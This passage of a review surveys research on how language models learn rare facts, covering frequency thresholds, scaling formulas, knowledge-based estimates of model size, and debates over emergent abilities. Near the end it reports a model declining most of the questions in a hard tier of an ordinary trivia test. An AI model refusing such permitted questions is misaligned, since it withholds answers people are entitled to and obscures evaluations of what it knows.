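Gu, Lyu and colleagues explain the jumps by treating the model like someone packing a knapsack. Training lowers the average loss, so an ideal model with limited capacity uses each unit of capacity where it lowers the loss most. This can produce a jump, as in a made-up example where capacity comes in equal blocks. The first five blocks used for web text lower the loss by 10, 7, 5, 4 and 2 points, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. Each block used for biographies lowers the loss by 3 points, and three blocks are enough to store them all.

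A model with four blocks uses them all for web text and learns no biographies. A larger model uses its fifth, sixth and seventh blocks for biographies, because each saves 3 points there and would save only 2 on web text. The share of biographies the model knows therefore rises from zero to 100% between four and seven blocks. If the biographies appeared twice as often, each block used for them would save 6 points, and the model would start learning them after using only two blocks for web text.

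The general version assumes that the loss on web text falls with capacity M as a power law, C + A × M^−α, where C, A and α are constants. One more unit of capacity then lowers that loss by α × A × M^−(α+1). Spending the unit on a fact instead saves an amount proportional to how often the fact appears. When facts make up only a small part of the text, setting the two savings equal gives the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning:

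threshold frequency ∝ 1 ÷ M^(α+1)

To test this, Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained models on text that included 10,000 biographies, which appeared at widely varying frequencies and together made up 1% of the text. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The theory got the general shape of this relationship right but somewhat overstated the benefit of size. It predicted a power of 1.283, based on a separate measurement of how the loss on web text fell with size. By the measured exponent, a model with ten times the parameters can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer, compared with about 19 times under the theory.

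It also led to the surprising prediction that a model might learn more if it trained on fewer facts. In one experiment, the 410-million-parameter model scored near zero when the mix included all 1.28 million people. The researchers also tried keeping only a random subset of the people while leaving the total share of biographies unchanged, so that each remaining person appeared more often. Accuracy rose to 23.5% with a quarter of the people and 39.8% with 56%, but fell back to near zero with 62.5%, when each person appeared too rarely. Since the model was the same size in every run, this is strong evidence that the obstacle was how rarely each person appeared.

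The theory describes an ideal learner and does not explain how ordinary training produces such an allocation. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism based on interference between tasks. They trained small artificial networks on a mixture of common and rare tasks, withholding a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then briefly bringing it back. Narrow networks learned the rare task each time it returned, then lost it as updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Wider networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those updates were weak and the networks retained the rare task until it next appeared.

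Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, which they trained on natural text with new tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. The small models could represent each rare task, so they failed because of what they learned from the mixture.

Accuracy is near zero both during a plateau and below the mixing threshold. A plateau ends once each person has appeared often enough in training, whereas below the threshold 3,000 exposures were not enough. But training time rises so steeply near the threshold that experiments can't easily distinguish a model that will never learn the facts from one that would need an impractical amount of training.

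### Adding invented facts to real training runs

Some researchers have added invented facts to the training text of ordinary language models. An early example is *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, by Chang, Park and colleagues. They added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to OLMo's training text. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart. They tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct ending of sentences about each passage.

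The probability a model gave to an invented fact jumped after each exposure and then declined, so the model learned the fact only if the gains built up faster than they faded. A 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter model, but earlier training on more text did not increase this gain. Chang and colleagues concluded that longer training helps mainly by presenting more facts more often.

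If the gaps between exposures to a fact are too long, each gain fades before the next exposure. Chang and colleagues use "learnability threshold" for the longest gap at which a model can still learn the fact. Extrapolating from forgetting curves, they hypothesize that a model never learns facts with longer gaps, however long it trains. The threshold also depends on batch size. With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, the estimated number of tokens before a fact faded completely was dozens of times smaller.

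Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, confirmed on a larger scale that spacing affects how well models memorise repeated passages. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, into which they had inserted biographies, test questions and other passages up to 256 times each. The models memorised a passage less well when the same number of copies was spread through the larger corpus, and they forgot passages that appeared only early in training. The number of exposures is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will know a fact. This agrees with Gu, Lyu and colleagues, who found that a fact's share of the text matters.

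The evidence on varied wording is less consistent. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models failed without it and answered almost perfectly with it. Chang and colleagues found that exact copies gave larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but these gains faded faster, so the two ended up about equal. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, suggest that batch size explains the disagreement. They trained OLMo 2 models on 36 recent papers, court opinions and medical case reports, and paraphrasing helped only with smaller batches. Chang and colleagues also used a different test from Allen-Zhu and Li, measuring probabilities in sentences rather than asking questions.

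Lee, Huang and colleagues rewrote the documents as blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions and answers. With the total amount of text held constant, this improved both recall of stated facts and simple inferences. The benefit was slight at 1 billion parameters and grew from 7 billion upwards, so small models may gain less from the web's many explanations of the same thing.

### What carries over to ordinary text

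Of the findings from invented facts, the importance of frequency carries over best to real ones. Gu, Lyu and colleagues repeated their experiment with Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 real people, mixed into the further training of a 410-million-parameter Pythia. Training on only some of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. Adding short summaries, with just a name, birth date and occupation, increased it about 20-fold, because each fact then appeared more often in the same number of tokens. They also found that larger released models can answer questions about less popular subjects, roughly as the power law predicts.

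The sharp jump in the overall score probably doesn't carry over to real facts. It depends on thousands of facts having the same frequency and difficulty, so that they all cross the threshold together, and real facts vary widely in both. A larger model also learns facts that are slightly too rare for a smaller one, so the average score can rise smoothly even if the model learns each fact quite suddenly. GPT-3's gradual improvement on TriviaQA is consistent with this explanation, but the abrupt rise among the nanochat models probably has other causes.

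These numbers don't apply to real training data either. Invented biographies accounted for 10–40% of the text in the main mixing experiments, whereas Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the tokens used to train OLMo 2. Web pages repeat many of Wikipedia's facts, so the share of text that states a given fact is hard to measure. Real facts are also related to one another. A model that knows a singer is Portuguese can guess her birthplace with better than random accuracy, but knowing which university the invented Anya Briar Forger attended doesn't help it guess where she was born.

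Finally, most of these tests were easier than zero-shot questions. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their models on thousands of questions, and Gu, Lyu and colleagues tested theirs with sentences that matched the training templates. A small base model that has learned the same facts could still score near zero on zero-shot questions.

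## How often a fact appears in the training text

In ordinary training text, a few subjects appear very often and most appear rarely. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports this pattern in OLMo 2's training corpus, even for mentions of countries. It also reports that models with 163 million parameters could not reliably learn the rarer facts from natural text alone. Any set of questions about real facts therefore mixes common facts with rare ones, and an average score can hide very different results on each.

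### Many thresholds in one average

Suppose a test has 300 questions. A third concern facts found in 10,000 training documents, a third concern facts found in 100, and a third concern facts found in only one. Three invented models answer this many correctly:

| Parameters | 10,000 documents | 100 documents | 1 document | All 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
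| 1 billion | 95 | 55 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 billion | 100 | 95 | 45 | 80% |

The overall score rises by 30 points at each step and shows no threshold. But the middle group goes from no correct answers to more than half, and the rarest group stays at zero until the largest model. If 80% of the questions came from the rarest group and 10% from each of the others, the same models would score 6%, 15% and 55.5%, and would seem to show a threshold.

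Real models show a similar contrast. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) had the Pythia models complete sentences about six kinds of fact, such as "The capital of Hungary is". The share completed correctly rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. But every model up to 2.8 billion parameters scored 0% on naming a book's author, while models with 1.4 billion or more scored at least 85% on capitals and official languages. These groups of facts differ in more than frequency, since a country's name often suggests its language but a book's title rarely suggests its author.

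*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) turns the averaging argument into a theory. It assumes that knowledge comes in separate pieces, each either learned or not, and that the frequencies of these pieces follow a power law. In this theory, models learn the most useful pieces first, and larger models learn more of the less useful ones. The average loss therefore falls smoothly as models grow, even though no piece is ever partly learned. A model also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each piece, so it learns rare pieces later in training. In controlled training on sequences of varying frequency, *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that larger models memorised a sequence of a given frequency rank earlier.

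If thresholds work this way, a small model should recall few facts that a larger model in the same family can't. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) found that a 12-billion-parameter model failed to recall 98% of the facts that a 31-billion-parameter model in the same family couldn't recall. But the questions were very hard. Five models in the study each failed on 67–93% of them, so much of that overlap could be due to chance.

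### Counting documents and deleting them

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to link a model's answers to counts in its training text. They ran a program that recognises people, places and things over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They dropped questions with a count of zero, assuming the program had made a mistake.

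The count is rough, because only a third of a sample of 300 documents for TriviaQA questions contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained something relevant. Counting documents that mention the subject, or those that mention the answer, was worse. When fewer than five documents contained both, neither count predicted whether a model would answer correctly.

Kandpal and colleagues gave each model four solved examples and scored its answers by exact match. The largest of the open BLOOM models, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those that had around 10,000. But high frequency did not make up for small size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM scored over four times as high as the 560-million-parameter version, so the smaller model must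 have answered fewer than a quarter correctly.

Human annotators did best on questions about the rarest facts, which is some evidence that these questions aren't inherently harder, although the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them. For a stronger test, Kandpal and colleagues changed the training text. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, then deleted every document relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, 100 from each frequency band. This removed about 30% of the corpus, and they trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so the deletion made little difference there.

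This experiment removed all the documents at once, so it shows that they matter but not how many of them a model needs. The evidence for a gradual effect comes from correlations and from training on invented facts at chosen frequencies. The correlations include those that Gottesman and colleagues found in LMEnt and those that Gu and colleagues found in the larger nanochat models.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts. On questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending this trend, they concluded that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong fine-tuned system. Their introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller, one quadrillion (10¹⁵). Even that is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest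 model they tested, so neither figure is a very reliable forecast.

### Rare facts that models store but don't give

The line also reflects only what the models answered, not what they had stored. In tests of recent frontier models, Calderon and colleagues found that the models had stored rare facts nearly as often as popular ones but recalled them less reliably. They argue that recall, more than storage capacity, is now the main obstacle for such models.

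Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, report a similar gap in OLMo 2 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They searched the training corpus for subjects that appeared exactly once and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. A classifier using the models' internal activations scored 84% on rare facts, while the models chose the correct answer 54% of the time. Part of this gap exists because the two tests have different baselines. On events after the models' release, which they could not have learned about, the classifier scored 51 to 64% and the models 33 to 44%.

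The gap between stored and expressed facts was narrower in larger models, but none of these models is small. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed most of Calderon and colleagues' storage tests, so missing knowledge is still the more likely explanation for its wrong answers.

### Which mentions count

The number of documents about a person may not predict whether a model can answer a question that uses one of the person's less common names. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models about the same facts under different names. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but it answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test on PopQA, switching names changed whether Pythia's answer was correct for 23.7% of the name pairs. Accuracy depended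 on how often the particular name appeared and on how often the subject appeared under any name, so what a model learns under one name partly carries over to others.

Facts about the same subject also differ in frequency, so a subject's overall fame is a poor guide to how often any one fact about it appears in the training text. Almost every text about a famous bridge contains its name, but few mention the year it opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared questions asking for a name with questions asking for a founding year. Models got 30% of the names and 26% of the years right for obscure subjects, and 73% and 47% for prominent ones.

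### A formula for size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works. The main analysis covers 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Dense models use all their parameters for every token, unlike mixture-of-experts models, which use only some.

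A program called SourceVerify scored each reference by comparing its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with catalogue records. Matching fields raise the score, and fields that contradict the record lower it, to a minimum of zero. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year, and no identifier, scores 0.6. A language model then judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic, and Smith and colleagues multiplied the two scores to get a quality between 0 and 1. An average quality of 0.08 therefore does not mean that 8% of the references were correct.

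Human reviewers' ratings matched SourceVerify's in 94.4% of cases, and every mismatch was a real paper that SourceVerify had failed to confirm. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors did this check.

The fitted formula is

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of OpenAlex works on the topic. The unit has to be billions, because with the full parameter count even the smallest model would score almost 1 on a topic with a million works. The formula gives these values:

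| Parameters | 32 works | 10,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

A model needs about 44 billion parameters for its predicted quality to pass 0.5 on a topic with a million works, and about 1.1 trillion on a topic with 32 works.

By these coefficients, having ten times as many works on a topic helps about as much as doubling the number of parameters. Frequency seems to have a weaker effect here than in Gu, Lyu and colleagues' experiments on invented biographies. In those experiments, a model with ten times the parameters could learn facts about 14 times rarer, while here it would make up for having about 1,600 times fewer works. However, the two measures of frequency are very different. A new paper on a topic mostly adds new facts and repeats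 few old ones, so ten times as many works means far less than ten times as many exposures to each fact.

Smith and colleagues' formula explains 60% of the variance across 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of the same size. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.32, while Qwen3 with 8 billion averaged 0.05, even though Fouilhé and colleagues report that Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The formula has no term for training length or for which text a model was trained on.

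Within the topics, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 could recall less famous papers than the 8-billion-parameter version. Among correctly recalled references, the median number of citations was 806 for the larger model and 2,419 for the smaller one.

### Templates instead of references

Models at the bottom of the curve produced lists of references, most of which weren't real. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave 215 references, of which SourceVerify could verify 22. Eight of its nine political science references were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and a "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

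These models had learned what a reference looks like but had learned few actual references, much as models trained on invented biographies learn that a birthplace is a city before they learn where each person was born. The prompt probably increased the number of invented references, because it required ten references and no commentary. A model that knew only two would have had to invent the other eight to comply.

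The size at which models rise above this floor depends on the model family. At 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 was clearly above it, but Qwen3 was not. The formula is not enough to establish what happens in much smaller models, because only one of the 16 models has fewer than 4 billion parameters. It would predict 0.02 for a 100-million-parameter model on a topic with a million works, but the study included no such model.

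### The 50-trillion-parameter estimate

Smith and colleagues use the formula to estimate how large a model would have to be to score 0.90 on the topic with 32 works. Their answer is approximately 50 trillion parameters. The printed coefficients give a smaller number:

log₁₀ P = (ln 9 + 5.19 − 0.46 × log₁₀ 32) ÷ 1.48 ≈ 4.52

so P is about 33,000 billion, or 33 trillion. Rounding doesn't account for the difference, since coefficients that round to the printed ones give between 32 and 35 trillion.

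The discrepancy matters less than the uncertainty in the fit. Raising or lowering the size coefficient by its standard error of 0.09, with the others fixed, changes the answer to 18 or 65 trillion parameters. Even 33 trillion is about 80 times the size of the largest model used in the fit. The largest model of known size that Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.43 on this topic, below the 0.56 predicted by the formula, so the true requirement could well be higher than either estimate.

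### Interference between stored facts

Smith and colleagues suggest that facts interfere with one another because a model represents each fact as a direction in a space that has far fewer dimensions than there are facts. The directions have to overlap, so when the model retrieves one fact it also picks up traces of others. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1 ÷ √N, which is 3.2% for 1,000 dimensions and 1.6% for 4,000. In this account, facts that appear more often in the training text have a stronger signal, and the model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference. A larger model has more dimensions and therefore less interference, so it can recall rarer facts.

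If signal strength and interference both follow power laws, their ratio depends on a sum of logarithms, as in the formula. Smith and colleagues added the S-shaped curve to keep the score between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that it doesn't follow from the theory. Their data can test only the combined result, not the separate power laws. The knapsack account of Gu, Lyu and colleagues also predicts that larger models learn rarer facts, so the fit doesn't favor interference over competition for capacity.

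The evidence is correlational, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, because they couldn't vary frequency while keeping everything else about a model the same. They tested one kind of fact, in English, with one prompt. They also had no access to the training text, so they used the number of works in a catalogue as a stand-in for frequency.

Word frequency in general text can be a poor stand-in for how often a fact appears in a model's training text. Fouilhé and colleagues used it to predict how often a model would give a country's real capital after reading a false one in the prompt. It worked reasonably well for 17 of 31 models, but not for the Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Those two models may have seen even rarely mentioned countries often enough to learn their capitals, or the word counts may not match their training text.

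### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If larger models know rarer facts, a model's score on a test of rare facts should indicate its size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li uses such a test to estimate the sizes of commercial models whose developers don't disclose them. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the average score rose by 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and a straight-line fit of score against the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variance.

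That fit and the much lower 60% in *Predictable Confabulations* measure different things. Li fitted one average score per model, whereas Smith and colleagues fitted a separate score for each model on each topic, based on at most ten references. When they averaged over topics, size alone explained 79%.

Li's straight line averages over tiers on which model size has very different effects. Ten times the parameters added 7 points on the easiest tier, 30 on the fourth and 2 on the hardest. On the third tier, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters scored near zero, while the largest open models scored up to 97%. Over all tiers, the line still gives about 24% at 1 billion parameters and 10% at 135 million, because the easiest tier consists of questions that a 0.5-billion-parameter model can answer.

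The study's design produces some of this pattern. Li sorted questions into tiers by which of six reference models answered them correctly, and dropped the roughly 15% that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. The test is therefore weak evidence that larger models know everything smaller ones do.

To check the method, Li estimated each open model's size using only the other 92. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. But the estimate for Nemotron-70B was about 490 billion parameters, and the estimate for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, was about 18 billion. Estimates for several small Qwen models were 30–40% of their true size. Li had excluded some models that refused too many questions or had been damaged by later tuning, so errors for an arbitrary model could be larger.

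Refusals are a particular problem when interpreting the scores of commercial models, because a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a smaller model or fewer stored facts. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to answer 85% of the questions on the fifth tier, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%.

The estimates for commercial models also depend heavily on the scoring. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers reran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the description in Li's paper. They also flagged about 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they present as a sign that the estimates are unreliable, not as a better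 estimate. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version no longer penalises wrong answers and gives 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tests how well a model continues fragments of well-known texts, and claims only a lower limit on the model's size.

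Li found that among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored no better than older ones of the same size. This finding held up in every reanalysis by the two outside researchers. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, indistinguishable from zero, while scores on reasoning tests rose quickly over the same period. Better training methods have evidently not made small models much more knowledgeable about rare facts. The result is weak evidence about the effect of training length, because Li compared finished models by release date and did not account for how many tokens each had processed.

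## Whether the threshold comes from the scoring rule

The scoring rule, like the mix of common and rare facts in a test, can make scores appear to rise suddenly at a particular model size. Researchers have argued for years about how many apparent thresholds the scoring rule explains, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the matter as contested.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. In their examples, the score stays close to chance up to a certain size and then rises well above it, so extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted the rise. GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters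 or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues thought this could mean that a model has to pass some threshold size to answer knowledge questions on many subjects.

But their evidence on factual recall is mixed. They sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests written by many researchers, by how scores changed with model size. Scores on general knowledge and on questions from Wikidata rose smoothly, while scores on Hindu mythology jumped. They also describe the TriviaQA curve as smooth and predictable. The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA, an earlier Google model, with 137 billion did not.

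### Multiplying the chances of each token

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that a model can improve steadily while its score appears to jump. They assume that the chance of producing the right token rises smoothly with model size. Exact match requires every token to be right. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right or wrong independently, then

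score ≈ (chance of getting one token right)^L

| Chance of getting each token right | One-token answer | Three-token answer | Five-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 30% | 2.7% | 0.24% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |

From the first row to the last, the chance of getting each token right grows fivefold, and the score on three-token answers grows 125-fold. On a graph of these scores, the first two models would appear stuck near zero and the third would appear to have gained a new ability.

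Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems. Exact-match accuracy seemed to jump when the answers were long. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to make the answer correct, they found steady improvement. They also report that more than 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities labelled emergent appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. They conclude that some reported emergent abilities are products of the measurement, but not that language models can't have any.

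Edit distance is a questionable way to score arithmetic. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 could be only one token away from the correct one but is off by 7,000.

The multiplication argument is weaker for most factual answers, because their tokens aren't independent. A model that has correctly begun an answer with "Franklin D." will almost certainly continue with "Roosevelt". Suppose a model gets the first of three tokens right 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and then gets each later token right 90% of the time. Its score is 8%, 24% or 41%, proportional to its accuracy on the first token. Dates are closer to the independent case, since knowing that someone was born in October doesn't help with the day or the year.

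The independent case therefore gives a rough upper limit on how much this effect could distort GPT-3's results. Its zero-shot score on Natural Questions rose from 0.64% at the smallest size to 14.6% at the largest, a 23-fold improvement. If every answer had three independent tokens and all questions were equally hard, the chance of getting each token right would have risen less than threefold, from 19% to 53%. Real names are often shorter and more predictable after the first token, so the distortion would be smaller.

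Answer length may also contribute to differences between kinds of fact. Pythia models with 1.4 to 2.8 billion parameters completed at least 85% of the sentences about capitals correctly but never named a book's author. An author's name is usually longer than a capital's, but length alone can't explain a gap that large. If a name took three tokens and a model had an independent 85% chance of getting each one right, it would still score about 61%.

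GPT-3's closed-book scores did not rise especially abruptly with model size. BIG-Bench measures abruptness by dividing the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the typical change from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). A perfectly even rise over eight sizes gives 7. GPT-3's values are 8.7 on Natural Questions, 9.4 on TriviaQA and 11.2 on WebQuestions. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer's team required a value above 100 before counting an ability as emergent. Berti's team considers that too strict and suggests that 20 might be enough, but all three of GPT-3's values are below 20.

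### How much F1 helps with short answers

F1 gives credit for each correct word, so it should soften any jump caused by exact match requiring all the words. But most accepted answers have only one to three words, and when the accepted answer and the model's reply are both one word long, F1 is the same as exact match.

When the model's answer and the reference answer each have three words, each correct word adds a third to the F1 score. If the model has a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of getting each word right, independently of the others, its average F1 is also 10%, 30% or 50%, while its exact match scores are 0.1%, 2.7% and 12.5%, so F1 removes the distortion completely. But if the model tends to get either the whole name or none of it, as it often will, F1 and exact match give nearly the same result.

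F1 also gives no partial credit within a word. A model may produce "Ouagadougou" in several tokens, and one wrong token makes the whole word wrong. When F1 is much higher than exact match, the difference may come from wrong answers that happen to share a word with the right one. A small model with a near-zero score on both measures probably gets few multi-word answers partly right.

Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with several other measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. These measures included BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU and one version of ROUGE can themselves turn a small improvement into a large one. BLEU in its usual form is also particularly unsuitable for short factual answers. It counts matching runs of up to four words, so even a perfect three-word answer can score zero.

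### No correct answers in 3,610 questions

A test can also miss progress because it has too few questions. Suppose a model answers none of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions correctly. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^3,610

The chance of scoring zero on Natural Questions falls to 5% when the true rate of correct answers, p, is about 0.083%, so a score of zero is still compatible with a rate that high. The corresponding rate is about 0.15% for the 2,032 questions in WebQuestions and 1.5% for a test with 200 questions. If all answers had three independent tokens, a model could have a 9% chance of getting each token right and still score zero on Natural Questions.

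Adding questions to a test lowers the smallest accuracy it can detect. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance. But this detection limit doesn't affect the low scores of the smallest GPT-3 and nanochat models, which all answered at least a few questions correctly.

For rates too low for an ordinary test, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, developed a method called PassUntil. It samples answers to a question until r of them are correct, where r is usually 1 or 2. The estimated success rate is

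r ÷ number of samples

If r is 1 and the first correct answer comes on the 4,000th attempt, the estimate is 0.025%. To limit computation, the researchers set a maximum number of samples per question, such as 100,000.

Researchers trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on writing code, working out dates and identifying films from emojis, which had been a standard example of emergence. The smaller models had success rates as low as about 0.001%, which would look like zero on an ordinary test, and these rates rose steadily with size. On five of eight other tasks, which required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, improvement accelerated with size more than the usual formula allows. Finer measurement made those curves smooth, but they were still hard to predict. On the remaining three tasks, one or two of the smallest models produced no correct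 answer even in 100,000 attempts.

The estimates can be too high when r is 1, because a lucky early correct answer raises the average a lot. If a model's true rate is 0.1% on every question, the average estimate over many questions will be about 0.7%. Sampling until the second correct answer and dividing 1 by one less than the number of samples avoids this bias.

Lucky guesses are a bigger problem for factual questions. Hu and colleagues designed PassUntil for tasks where random guessing scores zero, and they removed film titles that are common words, such as "it", because a model could produce them by accident. A model that has learned only to answer "Where was she born?" with a city will sometimes name the right one. If it chose among 800 cities with equal probability, PassUntil would detect a success rate of 0.125%, even though the model knows nothing about the person.

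To separate the two kinds of progress, a tester could ask the same question about other people and record how often the model gives the same city. Only a higher rate for the right person would be evidence that the model had learned something about her. Without this control, repeated sampling can show that a score of exactly zero is too low, but not that the model has begun to learn the facts.

### A threshold in the pretraining loss

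Another response to the dispute is to stop comparing models by size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compare them by pretraining loss, their average error in predicting the next token. They define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If L is the loss and η (eta) is the threshold, then

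score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f(L) increases as the loss falls. For models trained on the same number of tokens, the loss falls with the number of parameters N as

L = L∞ + (N₀ ÷ N)^α

L∞ is the level that the loss approaches as models grow, and N₀ and α are constants. The loss is below η when (N₀ ÷ N)^α is less than η − L∞, which gives a threshold in size:

N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

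Suppose η is 2.2, L∞ is 1.7, α is 0.25 and N₀ is 100 million. The threshold is then 100 million × 0.5^(−4), or 1.6 billion parameters. If training on more tokens lowers L∞ to 1.6, the threshold drops to about 770 million. The same ability can therefore appear at different model sizes depending on how long the models train.

Du and colleagues trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, starting at 300 million parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. On each test, models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

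TriviaQA scores rose smoothly from the start as the loss fell, with a correlation of −0.994 between score and loss. A Chinese set of closed-book questions gave a similar result. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The 12 test sets did not include Natural Questions, so this experiment can't show whether scores on it would rise smoothly or stay flat at first.

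The researchers scored TriviaQA by exact match, so all-or-nothing scoring alone was evidently not enough to create a floor. But they gave the models solved examples, so the result doesn't rule out a floor in zero-shot tests. MMLU also requires factual knowledge, yet its scores stayed flat for longer. Du and colleagues suggest that its questions are harder, and part of the delay could also come from models having to learn to choose among lettered options.

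They then tested whether MMLU's threshold came from the scoring rule. The probability that models gave to the correct option also began to rise only once loss fell below about 2.2. The Brier score, an error measure based on the probabilities of all the options, improved before that point. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to argue that LaMDA's jumps disappear under a smooth measure.

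A model's Brier score can improve without the model knowing more, however. In the version that Du's team uses, lower is better, and always giving option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on a balanced four-option test, while always giving each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither strategy uses the question, so a model can halve its score just by becoming less confident. The equivalent for a factual question would be learning which cities are common birthplaces before learning where anyone was born.

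### Models with equal loss and different scores

Pretraining loss is not always a reliable guide to what a model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) studied models trained mainly on English text and then further on another language. Including English in the further training did not change how well the models predicted text in the new language, but it was critical to their performance on other tasks.

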